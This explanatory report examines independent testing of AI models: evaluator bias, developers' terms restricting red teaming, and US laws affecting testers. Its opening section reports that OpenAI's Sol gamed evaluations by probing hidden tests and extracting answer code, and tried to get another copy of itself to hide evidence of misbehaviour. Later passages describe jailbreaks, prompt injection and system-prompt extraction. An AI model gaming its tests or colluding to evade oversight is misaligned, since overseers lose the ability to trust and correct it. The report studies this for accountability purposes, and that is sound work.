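The report on Sol is the better test of how OpenAI uses its power, because it contains unwelcome findings. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

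The cheating made METR's main measurement almost useless. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate for Sol was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said none of these figures was a robust measurement.

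METR also reported that, in some incidents inside OpenAI, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR about these incidents and then approved a post that mentioned them. This is evidence against the view that developers routinely use their review rights to suppress bad news.

METR's report on Sol is weaker evidence about findings that would seriously harm a developer's interests. METR concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and treated the discovery of the misbehaviour as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's monitoring. The report therefore gave OpenAI little reason to delay the model. A review would come under more pressure if it found that OpenAI should not release the model at all.

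A few published adverse findings also cannot rule out partial suppression. In the worked example, 30% of tests would lead to a published adverse report if developers suppressed nothing. If they suppressed half of those reports, readers would still see one from 15% of tests. Examples like Sol show only that developers don't suppress every unfavourable finding.

METR obtained better terms for a later project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the companies had the right to approve the public report. Although METR needs these companies' cooperation, it published the uncomfortable conclusion that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could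 not have made these deployments highly robust.

METR's account of how it wrote the report also gives some reason to worry about bias. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without readers learning of it. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships.

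A careful evaluator would anyway drop a claim it could not defend. There is bias if the evaluator would have kept a flattering claim with equally thin support, and METR does not discuss that comparison. The silent exit is the more serious weakness because it allows a disappearance from which readers learn nothing. Like METR's later admission about its Hugging Face report, this account is evidence that dependence on access can influence a report even without payment.

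### When the tester sells the defence

Security firms have long used flaws as advertising, and Schneier complained in 2001 that researchers did the same. An AI security firm can publish a high rate of successful attacks on a well-known model and offer its own filter as the solution. Such a firm benefits from exaggerating, so the worked example needs a false-alarm rate. Suppose the firm finds real flaws with probability 0.6, as before, but also announces a serious flaw in one of every five sound systems. With the same starting probability of 0.5, the probability that an announced flaw is real is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. For an adverse report from the earlier tester, who raised no false alarms, it was 1.

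A firm can easily inflate an attack success rate without saying anything false. Suppose it makes 100 harmful requests to a model and tries up to 20 wordings of each. If every wording has an independent 5% chance of working, about 64 of the requests will succeed at least once. The firm can then truthfully report a 64% success rate for a model that refuses 95% of individual attempts. Either rate may be the right one to use, depending on whether the attacker is a casual user or someone willing to keep trying for hours. Readers who see only the percentage cannot tell which rate it is.

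A firm with good reason to withhold its prompts can still publish the number of attempts, its definition of success, and the exact model and safeguards it tested. It should also publish how its own product performed on the same requests and how many harmless requests that product blocked. Anthropic's first classifier prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be usable, but it would have looked excellent in a comparison that omitted harmless requests.

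Exaggeration is probably easier to correct than omission. The developer has a strong motive to dispute an inflated claim, and can often run the attack itself if the firm making it shares the prompts privately. When a commissioned tester leaves something out, the only other party that knows may be the developer, which benefits from the omission. A firm's commercial motive is therefore a reason to ask for its method, but not a good reason to ignore the flaw it reports.

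### A comparison that would settle it

A trial like the one in Gujarat could measure bias in AI testing. A body independent of developers would randomly assign qualified evaluators to some models, pay them from a common fund and guarantee them a minimum period of access. For the other models, developers would choose evaluators in the usual way and give them the same access and time. A separate team would then repeat a random sample of tests from both groups. If dependence on the developer biases findings, the developers' chosen evaluators should miss or omit more of the flaws found in the repeat tests.

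The small number of leading models makes a trial difficult. It would need about 120 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between adverse-report rates of 30% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Few developers release leading models, so the trial would have to count many tests of each model, and those tests are not fully independent.

Planting flaws would give a clearer answer from fewer tests. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, an outside body could have a known flaw trained into some test versions of a model, then compare how often evaluators under different contracts report it. This would be better at detecting whether evaluators leave out flaws than whether developers suppress findings, because the developer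 would have to cooperate and would lose little by letting a planted flaw become public.

Measuring suppression requires a different record. Evaluators could deposit each draft with a trusted third party before the developer reviews it. The third party would publish only how many adverse findings the drafts contained and how many remained after the review, without revealing confidential details. The ratio would directly estimate w for findings that evaluators had written down. A few evaluators could start collecting this data without waiting for a trial.

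## What terms of use, licences and intellectual-property notices forbid

The terms of use that every account holder accepts usually require users to follow a separate usage policy. Developers choose the prohibitions in these policies themselves, as Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out. For a model that people can download, the developer can put the rules in a copyright licence instead.

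The contract that applies depends on how the researcher reaches the model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals. A business agreement covers the API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model. A researcher who tests both ChatGPT and the API has therefore accepted two contracts, plus a usage policy that applies to both services.

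### The clauses side by side

The table compares four developers' terms as of late November 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the document. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok models, dates its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) to August and its consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) to October. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) date from May.

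The Anthropic column covers only the usage policy. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include that policy in a longer contract, which can add other restrictions.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI | Midjourney | Research it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Bans it, along with "unsolicited safety testing"; may grant exceptions case by case | Bans it without prior authorisation | Bans it except for an official red team or with written consent | No specific clause | Jailbreak tests |
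| Reverse engineering | Bans it unless the law overrides the ban | No clause in the usage policy | Bans it unless the law overrides the ban | Bans it for the service and the images | Working out a model's design or hidden instructions |
| Automated collection | Bans it in services for individuals; businesses may use the permitted routes | No general clause in the usage policy | Bans bots and scraping | Bans all automated tools | Measuring how often a product fails |
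| Building other models | Bans it for competitors and substitutes, with a narrow exception | Bans training any AI model on outputs without prior authorisation | Bans it for competing models and products | Bans it for competing products | Training safety filters or safer open models |
| Publishing benchmarks | Allows evaluation and benchmarking within limits | No clause in the usage policy | No clause in the usage policy, but the terms require permission to use outputs | No clause | Comparing products in public |
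| Pre-release access | Beta terms contain no confidentiality clause | No clause in the usage policy | An undated customer agreement makes beta products confidential | No clause | Reporting flaws before launch |
| Submitted reports | May use feedback freely without paying | No clause in the usage policy | Takes ownership of feedback | No clause on flaw reports | Reusing one's own report |

### Testing without permission

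OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is the broadest of the safeguard clauses because a tester can break it without bypassing anything. Suppose a psychologist asks ChatGPT fifty questions that a person in a mental-health crisis might ask, then rates the answers. This is safety testing that OpenAI did not request. The same policy allows research, evaluation and benchmarking with the models, but that permission has limits and appears in the part about training other models.

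Other OpenAI documents are more permissive. OpenAI runs a public Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks even when they are not security vulnerabilities, so tests within its scope are arguably solicited. OpenAI's safe harbour has also mentioned academic research on model safety since January 2024. A researcher who reads only the usage policy would probably conclude that even careful work is unsafe, but might conclude otherwise after finding the other documents. OpenAI has had time to clear this up, since its *Usage policies* (2025) already contained the ban.

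Anthropic's clause is narrower. It prohibits intentionally bypassing the product's guardrails without authorisation, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that the model will read). The psychologist's questions would not break it, and Anthropic gives an email address for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful answers. But the clause also covers instructing the model to produce harmful output, so a plain request for such output could break it even without any trick.

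Rules about content can also restrict testing. Anthropic's examples of prohibited use include soliciting methods of suicide or self-harm. A researcher who asks Claude for such methods to check that it refuses has arguably broken the rule. Anthropic does tell users that being blocked does not in itself indicate a violation.

The policy's exemption for security research is of limited use to people who test Claude itself. It appears in the section on attacking computer systems and lets people use Claude to look for weaknesses in systems they own or have permission to test. The jailbreak clause is in a different section, with no such exemption. Anthropic also runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards. The policy presents these as a way to do legitimate work that the safeguards would otherwise block, not as permission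 to attack the safeguards.

Another Anthropic rule prohibits "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty towards its models. A tester who insulted a model for an hour to see whether this weakened its refusals would have to argue that the insults were needed.

SpaceXSI prohibits "adversarial prompting", a term that describes most red teaming. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* exempted people with the company's "official blessing", and the current one requires "official written consent". Written consent is probably harder to get, but a researcher who has it can prove it later.

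OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI therefore all require permission for independent jailbreak tests. Their usage policies do not explain how a researcher without a contract should apply or how long an answer will take. OpenAI does list what it considers when granting exceptions, including the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards around it. An exception covers only the approved partner and conditions, so another team would need its own to repeat the test.

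### Counting failures and looking inside

Measuring how common a flaw is takes many attempts, but OpenAI's terms for individuals ban automatic extraction of output. Its business agreement allows customers to extract data in the ways the service permits, so a researcher can run scripted tests through the API. These tests are useful for studying the model, but most people use the ChatGPT app, which can add instructions and filters that change the answers.

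Suppose the app gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations of a certain kind. A tester would need about 300 independent conversations of that kind for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point would take roughly 1,500 conversations, or 75 hours of typing at three minutes each, for one flaw in one version of the product.

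Midjourney bans automated tools altogether and allows each person one account. SpaceXSI prohibits bots and unauthorised automated access, though separate enterprise terms govern its API. Anthropic bans using multiple accounts to send similar inputs that break its policy. This ban would cover a study of whether the same jailbreak works on both free and paid accounts, unless Anthropic had authorised it.

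Bans on reverse engineering affect researchers who want to know why a product fails. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement defines reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks", meaning attempts to reconstruct a model or part of it from its answers. (ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* lists a later version dated 1 January 2026.) Midjourney's ban also covers the images its model generates, which could affect researchers who study them for traces of its training images.

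OpenAI's November 2026 policy adds a ban on trying to extract "protected reasoning" through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or a safeguard bypass. This reasoning can contain evidence that the final answer lacks, as it did in Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5. The policy now explicitly forbids outsiders without Apollo's access from using these methods to look for such evidence.

A researcher who breaks such a rule risks a legal claim as well as the loss of an account. Under OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI and its customers generally cannot claim indirect losses from each other, but a customer who breaks the agreement's restrictions, which include a ban on bypassing safety measures, loses this protection. A university that tested jailbreaks through the API without permission could therefore face a claim for indirect losses, although its total liability would normally still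 be capped at what it had paid in the previous year. A court might not uphold such a claim, but the university's lawyers may still advise against the study.

### Training other models on the answers

The largest change in OpenAI's November 2026 policy concerns copying. Users may not use its models or outputs to produce training material for models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's. The ban covers training data, training tasks, scores and corrections used as feedback, and data selection. It applies even if someone else trains the model.

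OpenAI's stated reason is that training on its outputs can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a real safety concern, since an equally capable copy that refuses less could be more dangerous. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models cheaply. The safety argument does not justify banning every kind of training, because some researchers want to use a model's refusals to make another model safer.

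The rule could also discourage evaluators from publishing their evidence, because it applies when evaluation outputs are later used or supplied for prohibited training. Suppose a research group publishes 1,000 full transcripts so that others can check its scoring, and a rival developer trains on them. The policy does not make clear whether the group "supplied" training material by publishing. A cautious group might release only scores, and readers would be less likely to find problems such as the shortcuts that inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4.

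The business agreement has a narrow exception for models that classify or organise data, as long as the customer does not distribute or sell them to others. A university could rely on it to train a filter that detects bad medical advice, but would lose the exception by releasing the filter. If the university kept the filter private, other researchers could read about it but not test it. The exception matters only if the filter would otherwise count as a competing model, which is possible because OpenAI offers its own moderation tools.

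Anthropic's rule is simpler and in one respect broader. Users need prior authorisation to train any AI model on Claude's outputs, even one that does not compete with Claude.

Downloadable models can come with much looser terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people copy, modify and redistribute the model and does not ban jailbreaking, automated testing or published benchmarks. But Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2, which was also downloadable, barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve other large language models. Meta could not take away a copy that someone had already downloaded, but the legal right to use it still depended on the licence.

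### Permission to publish

Database companies have restricted published tests much more directly. Oracle's licences have long required customers to get the company's consent before disclosing benchmark results. This is called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who published tests in the early 1980s in which Oracle's database performed badly.

Some cloud companies later wrote milder limits on publishing benchmarks. Amazon Web Services has let customers publish them if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and allow Amazon to publish tests of their products in return. This approach suits comparisons of speed and price, and for AI it would help counter the inflated attack rates that security firms can produce by trying many wordings. But it would need an exception for working jailbreaks, which testers would otherwise have to publish.

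None of the consumer terms and usage policies in the table bans benchmarking outright, as Oracle does, and OpenAI expressly allows it within limits. Ordinary comparisons of speed, price or mathematical skill are therefore unlikely to breach the contracts, provided the researcher collects the answers in a permitted way. But if a developer forbids jailbreak tests, a researcher who publishes a jailbreak success rate also publishes proof of having broken the rules, so the developer has little need to forbid publication.

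Other clauses can restrict publication less directly. SpaceXSI's consumer terms require users to get permission when using Grok's output or the company's name and logos, "as detailed in our Brand Guidelines". Under a literal reading, a researcher would need permission to print Grok's answers in a paper. The reference to branding suggests a narrower purpose, but the wording covers output in general.

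The "No Publicity" clause in OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship or the agreement without written permission. This looks like a normal protection against unwanted advertising, but it could also discourage a research organisation from announcing that OpenAI had suspended its account. Outsiders need that information to judge how OpenAI enforces its terms.

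Developers differ on whether early access is confidential. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer beta services for testing and evaluation, and the section on beta services imposes no secrecy. An undated customer agreement from xAI makes beta products confidential, so a customer who found a dangerous flaw in one might be unable to warn the public before launch. Contracts for commissioned testers go further, since their confidentiality terms can also cover the tester's own work.

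Sending a report to the developer can also affect what the finder may do with it. OpenAI's terms let it use feedback without restriction or payment, but the person who wrote it keeps the rights. SpaceXSI's terms transfer all rights in feedback, including intellectual-property rights, to the company, which may then use the ideas and techniques without naming the person who supplied them.

A flaw report with a proposed fix would probably count as feedback. If the transfer is valid, the researcher might need SpaceXSI's consent to reprint the report. The company doesn't need a transfer to repair a flaw, since a right to use the report would be enough. Researchers who plan to publish would be safer posting a dated copy of harmless findings before reporting them, but doing this with a dangerous flaw would defeat the purpose of private reporting.

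### Copyright, trade secrets and patents

A researcher with full permission to test a product may still be unable to repeat someone else's test of it. Copyright, trade-secret and patent notices create different obstacles, and one document can carry more than one of these notices.

Copyright protects the wording of a set of test questions but does not generally protect the idea behind them or the facts that the test reveals. The owner can stop others from reposting the questions, but anyone can describe the results and write new questions on the same subject. The restriction on reposting is serious when a small change in wording affects the model's answer. If a second team gets a different failure rate with its own questions, readers cannot tell whether the model has changed or the new questions caused the difference.

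Ownership of the questions also determines who can release them. For example, an independent group without Epoch AI's rights could not rerun FrontierMath on the problems that OpenAI owns, because it has never seen them.

Researchers may want to quote a system prompt, which is the set of instructions that a developer or app maker gives the model before the user types anything. Quoting it could help show, for instance, that an unsafe answer came from those instructions rather than from the model's training. A company could object that copyright protects the text, or that the researcher broke the contract by extracting it. Paraphrasing the prompt would help with the copyright objection but not the contractual one, and it would leave readers unable to run the model with the exact instructions.

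A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Marking a red-team report "confidential" is one of those steps. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement also protects unmarked information if the recipient should reasonably understand that it is confidential. The agreement treats independent auditors' reports on OpenAI's security as confidential. Customers can request one report a year, but they cannot publish it and may share it only with people who need to know its contents and have a duty of confidentiality.

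Secrecy can hide a red-team report's method as well as its findings. The prompts, scoring rules and number of attempts may all be confidential, even though usually only the prompts could reveal a working attack. The public would then see only one percentage in a system card.

A patent makes a method public but lets its owner stop others from using it for a limited time. If a security firm patented a way of generating attacks automatically, a university could read how it worked but would still need a licence to repeat the experiment. The Apache licence used for gpt-oss deals with part of this problem by giving users a licence to the patents that contributors' work on the software relies on. Users lose that patent licence if they sue anyone claiming that the software infringes a patent. The Apache licence does not cover an outside firm's patent on a testing method.

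### Who has lost access

The clauses matter less if developers rarely enforce them against researchers, but developers have wide powers to close accounts. Midjourney can ban a user at any time and for any reason. Its current terms describe no appeal against a ban, although the 2024 policy survey recorded an appeals process. SpaceXSI can suspend an account without notice and, where the law permits, without a reason, but offers an appeal by email. Anthropic can respond to a suspected violation with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. OpenAI's terms for individuals allow suspension for a breach, a legal requirement or a risk of harm, and offer an appeal. Its European terms also forbid misuse of the reporting and appeals processes, including clearly unfounded submissions.

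Reid Southen, the artist who reported Midjourney's plagiarism problem, lost his account after posting images that appeared to copy other people's work. In Xfire's *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement*, Southen argued that other people had posted similar images and that Midjourney had singled him out for his criticism. He added that this was not the first time. Midjourney reportedly did not fully explain which rule he had broken.

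Southen also pointed out that Midjourney changed its terms within 48 hours. Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements* confirms a change of this kind. Midjourney had previously threatened legal action only when an infringement cost the company money. It then explicitly prohibited infringing other people's rights, with legal action and a permanent ban as possible penalties. The timing fits Southen's belief that Midjourney was retaliating, but the company may also have noticed a gap in its rules.

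The current clause in Midjourney's terms forbids users to "try to violate" intellectual-property rights. Someone who wants to know whether Midjourney will reproduce a frame from a film has to ask for one, so the company could treat the test as an attempted infringement. The terms contain no exception for people who run such tests to expose the problem.

In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew its competitor OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had breached its terms, but made an exception for safety evaluation. The case shows that a developer can block commercial use without blocking safety tests. However, OpenAI is a large company that Anthropic has reason to cooperate with, and Anthropic's current usage policy gives independent researchers no equivalent general exception.

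In October 2026 a security researcher reported that OpenAI had closed his account. Only his side is available, and OpenAI's reason is unconfirmed. The closure could have been retaliation, a justified response to a breach or a mistake by an automated system, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats researchers in general.

### Why developers keep the clauses

A developer that monitors its service can see what users type but usually not why. A chemist checking a model's refusals and a criminal looking for a recipe may send the same request. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects that someone may be trying to plan or carry out violence, and lists attempts to get around the company's safeguards among the activities OpenAI may prohibit. If users could avoid suspension by claiming to be researchers, attackers would do the same.

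This is a good reason to ask for names and plans in advance from people who test whether a model will give weapons instructions. It is a much weaker reason to restrict a psychologist who tests how a chatbot treats distressed people, because real users already ask the same questions and the developer expects the product to answer them safely.

Developers may also want broad clauses because they cannot predict every form of abuse. A precise list of forbidden techniques would go out of date quickly and might show attackers what the developer had missed. But a developer can keep broad prohibitions and still clearly exempt good-faith research. HackerOne's AI safe harbour already offers wording that sets aside conflicting terms for such research.

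### What nobody has counted

Stanford HAI's 2025 brief stated that AI companies "often" block safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws. But the 2024 policy survey it is based on does not report how often companies suspend researchers.

The developers' own figures do not show how many good-faith researchers have been banned. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 7,900 a day, but Anthropic does not give a separate figure for researchers. The total does not indicate whether good-faith researchers held closer to one in 10,000 of the banned accounts, which would be 145 bans in six months, or one in a million, which would be one or two.

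Developers have also rarely explained individual bans. Of the ten leading developers that Stanford CRFM examined for its 2023 transparency index, only three disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. A researcher who receives no reason may not know whether the testing caused the suspension.

Developers could reduce this uncertainty without revealing anything about their safeguards. They could publish how many suspended users said in an appeal that they were doing research, how many of those users got their accounts back and how long it took. Some attackers would lie in their appeals, so the first number would overstate how many were real researchers. The number of restored accounts would be more informative, because the developer would have accepted that those suspensions were mistakes.

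People who never started testing are harder to count, and the informal conversations behind the 2024 proposal did not include them. It would be better to survey a random sample of people from university departments and security firms. Respondents would report whether they had considered testing an AI product, whether they went ahead and, if not, whether the contract or a lack of time or money stopped them.

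## Can developers enforce these limits in law?

A US developer can sue a tester for breach of contract, computer crime, copyright circumvention or misuse of trade secrets. Suppose a researcher opens an ordinary paid account, sends 2,000 jailbreak attempts through the API without permission and publishes the success rate. The table shows what the developer would have to prove for each claim, mainly under federal law.

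| Claim | What the developer must prove | Strength against this researcher | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The researcher accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | Breach is easy to prove, but a large loss is not | A signed testing contract, or a warning that the researcher ignored |
| Computer crime | The researcher entered a computer, or part of one, without authorisation; a civil suit usually also needs a loss of at least $5,000 | Weak while the account is open | Reaching other users' data, or returning after a ban |
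| Copyright circumvention | The researcher bypassed a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work | Weak, on the Copyright Office's reading of the law | Breaking encryption |
| Trade secrets | The information was a trade secret, and the researcher wrongly acquired, used or disclosed it | Weak for answers that any user could get | A non-disclosure agreement, or access gained by deception |

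### Breach of contract

Courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, so the developer's harder task is to show what it lost. Because the researcher paid for the 2,000 requests, the developer might have to claim the cost of investigating the account or the revenue lost from customers who left after reading the results.

US courts are wary of awarding damages for lost customers. In the 1990s, reporters for the broadcaster ABC lied to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion and secretly filmed how staff handled food. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that Food Lion could not recover damages for harm from the broadcast without meeting the constitutional standard for defamation, which normally requires a false statement. The court left the chain with $2 in damages for trespass and the reporters' disloyalty as employees.

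A developer can also ask a judge to order the researcher to stop. LinkedIn did this to hiQ Labs, a company that copied LinkedIn profiles to sell analyses of other firms' workforces. LinkedIn lost the early rulings, and appeal judges doubted that copying public pages broke the anti-hacking law. But in November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping. hiQ was a business copying data on a large scale, so a court might be more lenient with an academic. Still, the case shows that a contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim is doubtful.

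When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, it attached examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles. OpenAI replied in a February 2024 court filing that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts that violated the terms of use. OpenAI used the accusation to defend itself, not to claim damages.

### Computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. For years, prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms could violate the act. Under that reading, a developer could make conduct criminal by prohibiting it in its usage policy.

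In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination challenged the theory that breaking a website's terms is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). They planned to create accounts for fictitious job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited, and see whether the sites' algorithms treated them differently. This plan closely resembles an AI bias test. In March 2020, a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., decided that breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the CFAA, so the research was legal under that law. He dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research. Because he was a trial judge, his decision does not bind other courts.

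The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. Justice Barrett described this as a "gates-up-or-down" test.

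This helps a researcher who sends jailbreak prompts from an open account, because the developer has let them send prompts and receive answers. The developer could reply that its safety filter is a gate and a jailbreak gets past it. That argument seems weak when the model only writes an offensive answer, because the researcher has not reached any closed file or database. It is much stronger if a hidden instruction makes an assistant reveal another customer's emails.

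In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract can create one too. A contract that withdraws all permission to enter might therefore count as a gate, even if one that limits the purpose of a visit does not.

Researchers face more legal risk from ignoring a direct ban than from breaking a general rule. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California ruled that breaking a site's terms was not enough for liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But the court held that Power Ventures had acted without authorisation when it kept collecting data after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban could face the same argument.

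The US Justice Department reduced the criminal risk further in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy defines this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the findings mainly to improve the safety or security of that type of product or its users.

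Someone who finds that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women may not have found a security flaw, since no attacker is involved and nobody's data is exposed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose allies lobbied for legal protection of AI research, lists discrimination, inaccuracy, toxicity and synthetic intimate imagery among the subjects that existing protections may not cover. The policy mentions safety when describing how researchers use the information, but to be covered they must still have been looking for a security flaw.

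The department narrows this gap elsewhere in the policy by telling prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone broke the terms of a public web service. It gives the example of fictional accounts on hiring websites, which are almost exactly what the researchers in *Sandvig* wanted to create. A bias tester with an ordinary account is therefore unlikely to face federal charges, even without the protection for security research. But the policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can change it without Congress.

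### Copyright circumvention

Section 1201 of US copyright law creates a separate risk, because a person can violate it without copying anything unlawfully. Congress added it in 1998 to stop people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. It matters for AI research because the software that runs a model is usually copyrighted.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions to the ban on circumventing access controls on copyrighted works, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban harms their ability to use a class of works lawfully, or probably will within three years (U.S. Copyright Office, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works*, 2026). The Office also considers how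 the ban affects research and criticism, and how circumvention affects the works' market value.

For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the exemption would also have covered sharing the findings, methods and techniques. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and academic researchers filed supporting comments. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register must consult, favoured an exemption similar to the one for security research.

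The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. Perlmutter accepted that AI research was important but concluded that the problems "arise from third-party control of online platforms" (quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*), not from section 1201. A developer suspends a researcher through its control of its own service, and could do so even if section 1201 did not exist. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes Perlmutter's conclusion that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns".

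The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considered the reasoning good news. By its account, the Copyright Office decided that these common research techniques do not, on their own, break section 1201:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around limits on how many requests a user can send in a given time

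A researcher who receives a legal threat over a jailbreak prompt can now cite the Copyright Office's interpretation of section 1201. This helps, but it is less secure than an exemption because a judge could interpret the law differently. It also covers only that section, so an act it permits may still break another law. The clearest example is opening a new account after a ban, which the Office does not consider circumvention but which *Power Ventures* suggests may break the anti-hacking law.

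Other techniques remain risky. Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that has no security purpose, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Suppose a toy contains a small, encrypted language model. The existing exemption for security research would probably cover a researcher who decrypts the model to find out whether strangers can take over the toy, but not one who decrypts it to study racial bias.

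That exemption also offers little protection to people who test hosted models. It covers work on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. A hosted model runs on computers the developer owns or rents, so a researcher would need the developer's permission to bypass a real access control there.

The three-yearly process could not have granted everything in Weiss's request either. It can exempt people who bypass access controls, but not people who distribute tools for bypassing them, because separate parts of section 1201 prohibit that distribution. A paper describing a bias test is very unlikely to count as such a tool, but a program that decrypts models might. The code-hosting site GitHub received more circumvention complaints in 2025 than in any earlier year it has reported on, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out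 copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). GitHub attributed this partly to a few very large takedowns, so the increase is weak evidence of growing pressure on researchers.

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office published its proposals for that period on 28 October 2026, and its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) summarises them. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the exemption for good-faith security research, so it should continue.

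However, renewal keeps the existing wording, so it will not extend the exemption to research on bias or harmful answers. The Office has sorted the proposals for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, and any new protection for AI research would have to come through one of them. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. To succeed where Weiss failed, supporters of an AI exemption would need examples of useful research that section 1201 itself prevents, because examples of suspended accounts would meet the same objection as before.

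### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue someone who acquires a trade secret by "improper means", such as theft, misrepresentation or breaking a duty of secrecy. The company can also sue anyone who discloses or uses a secret they know was obtained this way. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering from improper means. A developer can still forbid reverse engineering by contract, but courts have not settled whether doing it in breach of that contract counts as improper means.

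The success rate in the worked example is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, since the researcher created it from answers that any customer could have obtained. A developer would have a stronger claim over a hidden system prompt. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for trade-secret theft, alleging that someone at Pathway had posed as a medical professional to get access and then used prompt injection to extract the assistant's hidden instructions. The alleged deception and the rivalry between the companies make the case very different from independent safety research, but a developer could make a similar argument against a researcher who lies about being a doctor to test a medical chatbot.

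Automated collection can also weaken the defence that information was public. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many quotes by machine could be improper even though anyone could have looked up a single quote. A few thousand test answers are unlikely to reveal a comparable secret, but a project that tries to reconstruct a model from its answers might.

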